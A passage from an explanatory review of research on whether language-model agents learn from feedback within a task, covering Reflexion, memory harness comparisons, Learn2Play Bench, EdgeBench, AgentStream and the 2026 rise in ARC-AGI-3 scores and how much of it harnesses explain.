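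The size of this error depends on how reliable the expert is and how informative the feedback is. If the expert in the box example were right only 60% of the time, the mistaken belief after one failure would be 27%, close to the correct 20%. If the good box always paid, a single failure would convince both learners that A is bad. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the delusion is small when observations are informative. The delusion should therefore be strongest where feedback is noisy or vague, as in a bandit problem or after a bare "Nothing happens".

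### Has anyone found this delusion in a language model?

There appears to be no direct test on a large language model. The closest is an experiment in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which trained a very small network of the same general type on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts always knew the full code, but the network was not given it.

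As expected, the network was far too confident that the lock would open after it had set the last five switches, because no expert in its training data had set them wrong. Further training on its own games, with failures marked, cut the measured error in these predictions from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem, in which a model chooses moves as if its later moves will be as poor as those in its training data. In their example, a player picks one of two cards in each of three rounds. Picking diamonds three times always wins, while starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows. If the training data come from random players, two thirds of the winning games start with hearts, because few random players pick diamonds three times. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with hearts,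 even though it could always win by picking diamonds every round. This could make a model avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, but again the experiments used only small networks and simple games.

Researchers could test this on a large model fairly easily by showing it the same choice and the same failure, and varying only whether the choice came from the model itself, an informed expert or a coin toss. A model without the delusion should rate the box higher when the expert chose it, while a deluded model would treat its own choice like the expert's.

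### Would a larger model or longer reasoning help?

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Larger model | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness | No clear prediction | Helps if the model plans what to try |
| Frequency bias | Helps if the cause is a lack of ability | Helps if the model compares the rewards |
| Gap between knowing and doing | No clear prediction | Little help, since the reasoning is already right |
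| Trouble choosing at random | No help | No help |
| Wrong beliefs | Helps where general knowledge fits | Helps if it leads the model to check |
| Own action as evidence | No help | Helps only if the model discounts its own choices |

Making a model larger does not fix the mistake in the last row, because even a perfect predictor of the training data would make it. Douglas and colleagues expect training on the model's own actions to help. Most current models have had some of this training, so the delusion should be weaker in them than in models trained only to predict text.

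Size reduces frequency bias, as the drop from 96% to 14% in Gemma 2 shows. That drop is also some evidence against the delusion as a general explanation, because a deluded model should grow more confident in an action the more often it has chosen it, and the largest Gemma model did the opposite. The delusion fits better with Sinha and colleagues' experiments, in which models read errors planted in their own histories, because reinforcement learning protected the models but size did not. However, simple copying would explain those results equally well.

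The evidence on greediness is less clear. Gemma's coverage rose between 2 and 9 billion parameters, but not between 9 and 27 billion. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5 committed to one helper as early as far smaller models did, and they conclude that the failure is structural rather than a lack of ability.

Written reasoning helps more consistently. It raised the larger Gemma models' coverage of 10 buttons from 25% to 65%. It also reduced the gap between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that models don't simply ignore their own conclusions. But it has not removed the problem. Guiomar and colleagues found that extended reasoning improves the conclusions models draw from results much more than it improves their choice of what to test.

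Claude Opus 4.5 explored thoroughly and GPT-5 committed early, but the two models had different instructions. Claude only had to explore, while GPT-5 had to get questions answered, and the weaker helper got 50% of them wrong, against 40% for the other. A strong model may therefore be able to explore well but explore too little when it also has a reward to earn. Asking models to balance exploration and reward does not seem to be enough. When Choi and colleagues told models in larger teams to weigh exploration against using the best partner so far, the models often did worse than they would have by picking partners at random.

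## Does keeping a record of past attempts let a frozen model learn?

To let a frozen model use its earlier episodes, the harness has to save something from each one and put it in the prompt for the next. It can save:

- Raw histories: the full text of earlier episodes, with every observation, action and score.
- Reflections: the model's own comments on why an episode went badly and what to try next.
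- Lessons: general rules or strategies that the model draws from one or more episodes.
- Workflows: sequences of steps that worked, written so that the model can reuse them.

Raw histories preserve all the evidence but quickly fill the prompt. The other three are shorter, but the model has to decide what mattered and can get this wrong.

### One cycle of Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of writing reflections in *Reflexion*. They tested it with GPT-3 in ALFWorld, using a prompt format called ReAct, in which the model writes down its thoughts between actions. In one of their examples, the task is to examine a mug under a desk lamp:

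1. The model acts. It searches the drawers, goes to desk 1, where there is a mug and a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then decides to look for a lamp, walks to desk 2, where there isn't one, and twice tries to use the lamp. Both times the reply is "Nothing happens".
2. The harness judges the episode. ALFWorld only signals success, so the harness declares a failure if the model gets the same reply to the same action more than three times in a row or takes more than 30 actions.
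3. The model reflects. It receives the trajectory and the verdict, and writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to go there first.
4. The harness stores this paragraph. It keeps only the last three reflections, so that the prompt stays short.
5. The room resets and the model tries again with the reflection in its prompt. It goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

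The model's mistake was walking away from the lamp, but it wrongly attributed the failure to looking for the mug first. In the successful episode, it again took the mug before using the lamp. The reflection helped because it recorded the lamp's location, and the room was the same in both episodes.

The agent that retried with reflections solved 130 of the 134 tasks in up to 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so luck does not explain the gap. The comparison does not show whether reflections are better than raw histories, because the second agent had neither. But in a test on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than adding only the previous attempt.

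Reflexion did not help with every task or model. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method fails when a task requires varied exploration. In programming, StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of the problems with or without Reflexion.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

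Li and colleagues' *Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, tests whether agents can learn rules they could not have known beforehand. In one of its 20 text games, the player has to work out a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts and refuses. The game describes the situation and lists the valid actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

Fifteen of the games last five episodes, and five harder ones last ten. Each agent plays every game in three trials and starts each with no memory of the others. A score of 100 is the best possible result, or an estimate of it where the true maximum is unknown. The five harder games together count as much as the other fifteen.

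Learning gain is again the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three. In one trial of GEMFORGE, a game about combining ingredients into valuable gems, an agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. Its gain was ((83 + 83) − (46 + 81)) / 2 = 19.5 raw points, or about 2.5 on the common scale.

Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model save files and run programs as well as play. They also recruited 21 to 30 college students per game, who played without AI tools or code. The table shows some of the results.

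| Player | Best episode | Average episode | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The top four models' gains are too close to rank, since a model's gain typically varied by about four points between trials. All four gained about twice as much as the average student.

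Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans scored higher than any agent. But the human figure for each game is the best score among more than 20 people, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. Taking the best of 20 trials would raise the models' figures too.

In games that stayed the same, the best human players changed their actions more from one episode to the next than agents running on Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, the humans immediately beat all their earlier scores in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 22% of cases for the agents. With so few human cases, this difference could be due to chance.

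### What this does to the original claim

The models in OpenCode had tools as well as memory, so we can't tell from their gains how much the memory contributed. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of memory in a simpler experiment. They gave three models a plain harness that either deleted each episode or copied its full text into the prompts of later episodes.

| Model | Average score without memory | With raw histories | Learning gain without memory | With raw histories |
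|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | +0.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | −5.1 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 | 37.3 | −0.1 | +5.9 |

These models meet both parts of the test for learning from feedback. Their later episodes go better than their earlier ones, and better than the same number of attempts without a record. Zhang and colleagues' claim that language models cannot modify their policies in response to feedback is therefore false for these models, at least when the harness keeps the feedback in the prompt. The claim was already doubtful when they made it in 2024, because Reflexion had improved GPT-3's results in ALFWorld the year before.

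A weaker version of the claim still holds for weaker models. GPT-5 Mini's best episode averaged 48.7 both with and without raw histories, so the record made its play more consistent but didn't help it find anything better. Its gain of +9.2 in OpenCode is also less impressive than it looks, because it started from a poor score and averaged less there than in the plain harness with no memory.

### Rules or remembered moves?

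In a game that never changes, an agent could improve by copying its best sequence of actions and altering a step or two. This would be the kind of copying Kwon and colleagues found when false rewards barely changed a model's improvement. Li and colleagues did not falsify scores, so their results can't show how much the agents relied on the score rather than the game's other replies. But copying is much less useful in the ten games whose details change between episodes.

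The strong models improved in these games too. Opus 5 in OpenCode gained 22.9 points in the changing games and 19.9 in the fixed ones. Kimi K3 with raw histories gained 18.2 and 15.8.

These are different sets of games, so Li and colleagues also ran the changing games with the changes switched off and compared each model's average gain in points per episode. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per episode when nothing changed and 3.5 when the details changed. Claude Sonnet 5's gain fell from 4.9 to 2.2, so much of what it learned applied only to one version of the game.

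In SYNERGYCORP, the player has to please a series of bosses within 30 actions. In the tenth episode of one trial, Opus 5 reached the maximum score of 137 by using what it had learned about which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferences. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. In the game about the king's tastes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in several episodes, although the menu changed and the king had already refused dishes in that position.

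### Raw histories or lessons?

Li and colleagues compared six ways of handling memory in otherwise similar harnesses. Of the two not yet described, ReasoningBank writes short lessons from both successes and failures, while EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game after each episode. Each cell gives the average score, then the learning gain.

| What carries over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
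|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 / +0.3 | 36.6 / −5.1 | 30.5 / −0.1 |
| Raw histories | 48.0 / +16.9 | 48.2 / +11.4 | 37.3 / +5.9 |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | 40.4 / +14.8 | 48.8 / +11.6 | 34.4 / +3.6 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 / +8.3 | 45.3 / +12.3 | 32.5 / −0.4 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 / +1.8 | 51.3 / +9.4 | 31.8 / +7.4 |
| Workflows from successes only | 37.0 / +4.8 | 37.8 / +0.7 | 28.9 / −2.9 |

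Raw histories came first or tied for first on every measure with Kimi K3, but came first on none with Opus 5. For Opus 5, however, the differences in gain between raw histories, reflections and lessons are well within the variation between trials.

Li and colleagues attribute the Kimi K3 result to the damage that a premature conclusion can do. Their example is the GEMFORGE trial described above, which used EvoTest with Opus 5. The agent had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its instructions included a rule against fusing any gems from the two higher tiers. That ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. An agent with the raw history would have seen one failed fusion and could still have tried another.

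The ban can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's score had already been stuck at 83 for two episodes before it appeared. Li and colleagues say that this example does not prove the cause. An agent can also form false rules when it keeps the evidence. In another trial, Opus 5 could still look back at its earlier play in OpenCode, but after a failed fusion it decided "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

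Which kind of record works better may also depend on whether the game changes between attempts. Opus 5 averaged 47.3 with raw histories and 42.0 with reflections in games that stayed the same, but 49.4 with raw histories and 56.6 with reflections in games whose details changed. This makes sense because an exact map or recipe is useful when the same game comes back, while a general rule is easier to apply to a new version. But with three trials per game the pattern is only suggestive, and Kimi K3 did better with raw histories in both kinds of game.

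Workflows did worst overall, probably because this method discards failed episodes. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, a small model learned to sort customer queries best when it saw only its correct answers. But in a game with hidden rules, an agent may have few successes to learn from at first, and its failures show which ideas to rule out.

Raw histories are expensive. With Opus 5, they cost about $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for reflections.

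### How a false rule can survive its own deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, offer stronger evidence that stored rules can do harm. They tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The agents built up memories over ten rounds on one set of tasks, then attempted different tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded on 53.5% of the new tasks with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored rules and summaries, and 49.3% with both. The plain ReAct agent averaged about 41%.

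In a more direct comparison, two versions of an agent each used past trajectories to write guidance for the current task. One then deleted the guidance, while the other kept it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance deleted | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
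| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Both versions summarised experience, so the damage came from keeping the summaries rather than from writing them. It was greatest for Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model.

Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent stores the false rule that fusing gems never works. It stops fusing gems, so its later trajectories contain no successful fusions. If the harness deletes the rule and asks for new lessons, the model may infer the same rule again from these trajectories. Deleting guidance can't completely remove the problem, because the trajectories it influenced remain in memory. Their evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which does not show that one caused the other.

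The version that deletes its guidance also moves some of the exploration from the model to the harness. For each task, the harness chooses whether to show the model raw trajectories or ask it for action patterns, a plan or warnings based on past failures. It treats this choice as a bandit problem and picks an option using a rule similar to UCB, based on how well each option has worked on similar tasks.

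### Knowing the rules but planning badly

An agent can learn a game's hidden rules and still lose. In HAUNTED INN, the player must assign rooms to guests without breaking unstated taboos. In one trial, Opus 5 correctly recorded that actors and scholars must not have neighbouring rooms and that guests with lanterns must not have the mirror room. But it then gave each arriving guest any room that was safe at the time, and had no safe room left for the last actor.

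The memory had worked here, and the model's mistake was not considering guests still to come. In the next episode, the model kept rooms free for the guests who were hardest to place. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200, but the guest list had also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the new plan.

Some harnesses, such as OpenCode, make this kind of planning easier by letting a model check a plan or run a calculation before it acts. In MODEL AUDITOR, where the player must predict a machine's outputs, Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the hidden formula and then scored 100 twice.

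The harness also has a large effect on learning. Opus 5's gain was +21.3 in OpenCode and +27.1 in Claude Code, which Anthropic develops for its own models. On ARC-AGI-3, another set of games with unstated rules, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserves its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Twelve hours of experience, or six fresh starts

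Games are short compared with most work. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software projects, scientific analyses and mathematical proofs. The agents could run their own tests at any time and submit their work to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

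S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the level at which the curve flattens, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β is the steepness. The fit is very close, but a best-so-far score can never fall, and it would also rise for an agent that learned nothing and kept trying.

ByteDance Seed therefore compared two versions of an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One worked for 12 hours without interruption. The other made six two-hour attempts, with everything deleted in between, and kept only its best score. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so having several chances to get lucky can't explain the whole improvement.

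The 6.9-point gap is harder to attribute to learning, however, because the continuous agent kept its files as well as its feedback. A programmer who lost all their code every two hours would fall behind even if they remembered everything they had learned. To separate the effects of files and feedback, researchers could let the restarted agent keep its best work but delete its notes and the judge's comments.

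One detailed record does show feedback guiding the work. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of a gravitational wave, and the judge scored each part of the result separately. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. The largest jump came after the separate scores showed that its estimate of how the two black holes moved was the weakest part. The agent concentrated on that estimate and raised its score from 64 to 89 within an hour. With only an overall score, it would have had to work out by itself which part was weakest.

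More room for the record also helps. Opus 4.8 did better with a prompt limit of a million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. If the larger prompt mainly helped the agent learn from a growing history, that gap should have widened.

ByteDance Seed also report that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured it as the improvement over two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about equally. A larger share of newer models' submissions were improvements, which is consistent with better use of feedback. But a model that is better at engineering would also improve more in two hours.

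### When every task is different

In most of these experiments, the agent returns to the same game or project, whereas an office assistant gets a stream of different tasks. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five memory methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including software repairs, web research and customer service. They never told the agents whether an answer was correct, so the agents had to judge their own success from error messages and other signs.

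Memory barely helped, raising scores by an average of 1.4 percentage points when each benchmark had its own memory and 0.9 when tasks from all six were mixed together. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about two points and Claude Opus 4.7 about one, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than without memory. Each benchmark had 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points on that benchmark, and differences this small are weak evidence that memory helps or hurts.

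How an agent retrieves its memories seemed to matter more. ACE, which puts its accumulated strategies directly into the prompt, gained 2.3 points when each benchmark had its own memory but lost 1.3 when the tasks were mixed. A lesson from repairing software probably distracts a model that is handling a customer service call. A-Mem, which retrieves only notes related to the current task, gained about two points in both cases.

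Yan and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because GPT-5.4 solved too few tasks to collect useful experience. The contrast with *Learn2Play Bench* points to two other reasons. One task in the stream revealed little about the next, whereas in the games the same hidden rule applied in every episode. An agent in the task stream could also store a wrong answer as a success, while the agent in the games saw its true score. Strong models can learn from a record of past attempts, but only if it contains reliable information relevant to the next attempt.

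*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each made up of five linked assignments in the same job. The links are meant to make earlier work relevant to later assignments. For example, an agent first lists the bug fixes that affect a computer chip and later tests them. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments. Allowing one revision after feedback raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 points, but the CLE Team (2026) did not compare this with a second attempt without feedback, or with an agent that had no memory. The low scores show that the assignments are hard, but they don't show that the agents failed to learn from earlier ones.

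A high score is just as ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had models repeatedly play part of the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. In its early experiments, their scores stayed roughly flat. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest models have played better on average than the median human. That could be because they now learn from one game to the next, or because they already play well in the first game.

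## Why did scores on games with unstated rules rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in 2026?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets tests of general reasoning, built ARC-AGI-3 from 135 small new games so that familiarity with a game could not explain a high score. The games have no stated rules or goal. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. By December, a language model had scored 100%.

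Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers avoided similarities to existing games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have found out so far.

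*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes one of the public games, LS20. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player sees only coloured shapes and has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things.

### A score that counts actions

For each level that a model finishes, the credit depends on how many actions it took:

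S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is a human baseline. Ten people try each game without preparation. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finish by their number of actions and sets h to roughly the middle number, which is the third lowest if four or five people finish. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and using fewer actions on other levels can't make up for them.

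These games are a good test of learning within a task. A game returns only the new grid and the number of the current level, so the model has to infer the rules from what its actions change. Experiments count as actions too, which rewards a model for choosing informative ones. *VISTA* (2026) points out that the levels of a game share their basic mechanics, so a rule learned early helps in the later levels, which carry the most weight. The foundation checked that a million random actions would not beat any level after the first, so luck has little effect on the score.

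The score also depends on other abilities, such as recognising objects in a grid of thousands of cells. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with hidden rules, includes close imitations of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, written as short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions, although it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Some of its trouble on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from reading the grid rather than from learning the rules, but the text versions were not exact copies.

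Scores below 1% are not evidence of learning, because even random play sometimes gets through a first level. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes only the first and takes three times as many actions as the baseline earns (1/3)² × 1/21, or about 0.5%.

### Nine months of results

The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. These hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation never uses the public games for official scores, because developers can prepare for them. To demonstrate this, it published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human play.

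The table shows official scores under two harnesses. The standard harness gives the model no tools and carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from before each reply and condenses long histories.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
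| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Progress was slow at first. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5's score, which the news site The Decoder reported, was about four times the previous record. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

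A typical person scores well below 100%, because the baseline comes only from people who finished the level. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The formula squares the ratio, so the scores also exaggerate some differences. A model that finished every level would score about 8% if it took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, and 63% if it took 1.26 times as many.

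### What the harness threw away

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the standard harness.

The first was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model touches the marker in LS20, sees its symbol turn and concludes that the marker rotates symbols. The harness deletes that conclusion before the next action. The model can still see its past moves and any brief notes it wrote, but it has to work out again what they mean. OpenAI saw the model think for a long time before each action and still make little progress.

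The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. Even an efficient agent in Zeng and colleagues' experiments took 65 actions to finish one level of LS20. The model could therefore lose the evidence for a rule before it finished the level where it had found the rule.

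OpenAI changed both features. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history grew too long, a summary replaced it, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public set, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the standard harness had tested Sol under conditions its training had not prepared it for.

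OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games give some idea of the effect of losing the reasoning. Each cell shows the score and the price of the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
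| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning before each action raised the score by 24 points. It also lowered the price, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference to the score. This would make sense if the model spent much of its reasoning in the standard harness working out conclusions it had already reached.

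Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This result fits the account above less well, because there was no private reasoning to preserve. Either the better record of the game was enough, or the model reasoned in its visible replies.

A model that loses its conclusions has learned from the feedback and then forgotten what it learned, which is a different failure from exploring too little or holding a false belief. Forgetting is unlikely to explain GPT-4's failures in bandit games, because the prompt already contained all the evidence the model needed.

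### Writing the rules as a program

Some harnesses go further and have the model write down its conclusions in a form that a computer can test. In Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built, the model writes a program that predicts what the game will show after each action. A cycle in LS20 might go as follows:

1. The model writes its current understanding of the game as code, for example that moving right shifts the carried symbol one place and leaves its colour unchanged.
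2. The harness replays every action so far through this program and lists the predictions that don't match what happened. The model revises the program.
3. The model sets a target, such as reaching the goal or testing something it doesn't understand, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that should get there. This search costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. When the symbol unexpectedly turns from orange to blue, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

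Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and two settings of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the standard harness, and between 45.4% and 62.3% in ordinary coding harnesses, where they could keep notes and run code. With Schema, they scored between 86.1% and 99.2%. Fable 5 finished the games with 57% as many total actions as the human baseline.

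To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to learning from feedback. Without the forced stop, 58% of the model's actions came after a prediction had already failed within the same plan. In one level of LS20, the model assumed that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign of a mistake, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. The feedback was available, but the model kept following its plan without reconsidering it. Schema helps partly by making the model stop and examine failed predictions.

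Checking the program against past actions helps catch new rules that contradict old evidence, a problem that can also go unnoticed in written lessons. In a game with mirrors, a version of the agent without this check revised its program to suit the current level, and the share of the earlier history that the program explained fell from 98% to 65%. Searching for plans helps even when the rules are right. In another level of LS20, an agent without the search had a program that passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65.

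Zeng and colleagues' best results come from public games, which developers can study while building a harness. In their first announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they also reran any game in which a model scored below 80, using another model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. The later paper reports each model separately and adds a test on the 21 public games of *DiG-bench*. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of these games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it, so most of the advantage disappeared when the model reasoned for longer.

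Writing the rules as a program may not be essential either. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, describes a harness that keeps the whole history in a log and lets the model retrieve the parts it needs. It scored about as well as Schema and a similar harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. But the models in Strands' harness wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, so they still used code to study the history.

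### A competition entry that learned from its own files

The annual competition runs without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours. Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, according to Faisal, but no team met the conditions for the $700,000 grand prize.

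Frieder's agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, so it can still use them when its prompt fills up and it has to start a new one.

Neither submission trains the model's weights on the test games, so the agent can learn about a game only through its prompt and files. One of them switched after six hours to weights from earlier reinforcement learning, but that training did not use the test games. The result shows that an open model can learn unfamiliar rules from feedback without training on those games. It does not show how much the files contributed, and Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together.

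### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW objects that these scores come from different harnesses and says the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. It attributes the 99.9% to "an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 30% to 100% with NVIDIA's harness, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA (2026) also credits system design for this result. But the 100% comes from the public games and the 30% appears to be the official score on the harder hidden ones, so the comparison probably overstates the harness's effect.

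GPT-5.6 Sol provides a cleaner comparison, because four harnesses have run it at maximum effort on the same public games:

| Harness | What the model has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own brief notes and recent history | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its past reasoning and a summary of older history | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness | Files and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
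| Schema | Tested rules, a planner and forced stops | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so the harness accounts for the entire 83-point difference. The choice of harness changed Opus 5's learning gain far less in Li and colleagues' games.

The evidence that better models raised the scores is just as strong. Under the standard harness, the top score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. The same two settings that raised Sol's score to 38.3% on the public games are also the main features of the adapter Astra used. With that adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort on the harder hidden games. That 60-point gap must come mostly from the newer model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, also credited Astra with a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns.

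The effect of a harness depends on the model and the game, so it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages. In the foundation's early tests with Claude Opus 4.6, a harness from Duke raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness had been developed with three public games in mind.

In judging whether a frozen model can learn from feedback, what the harness provides matters more than how many points it adds. The adapter only lets the model keep its own thoughts and adds no ideas about how to explore or plan, so Astra's near-perfect score is good evidence that the model itself can learn the rules of a new game. Schema provides a method that people designed, including the instruction to stop after a failed prediction. Its results show what a model can do with that method. Performance dropped when the stop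 was not enforced, which shows that Opus 4.8 did not reliably follow the method unaided.

The foundation originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the designer's. It now reports scores with and without them. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are "a potential parity issue" but acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

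Training may also explain some of the rise under the standard harness. According to Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ended before the release of ARC-AGI-3 has scored above about 30% with that harness. Later models could have practised on the public games or on imitations of them. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their number code for colours without being told it. Such practice could teach a model how to explore these games, but it would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game from the results of its own actions.

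## Can learned values correct the probabilities of candidate actions?

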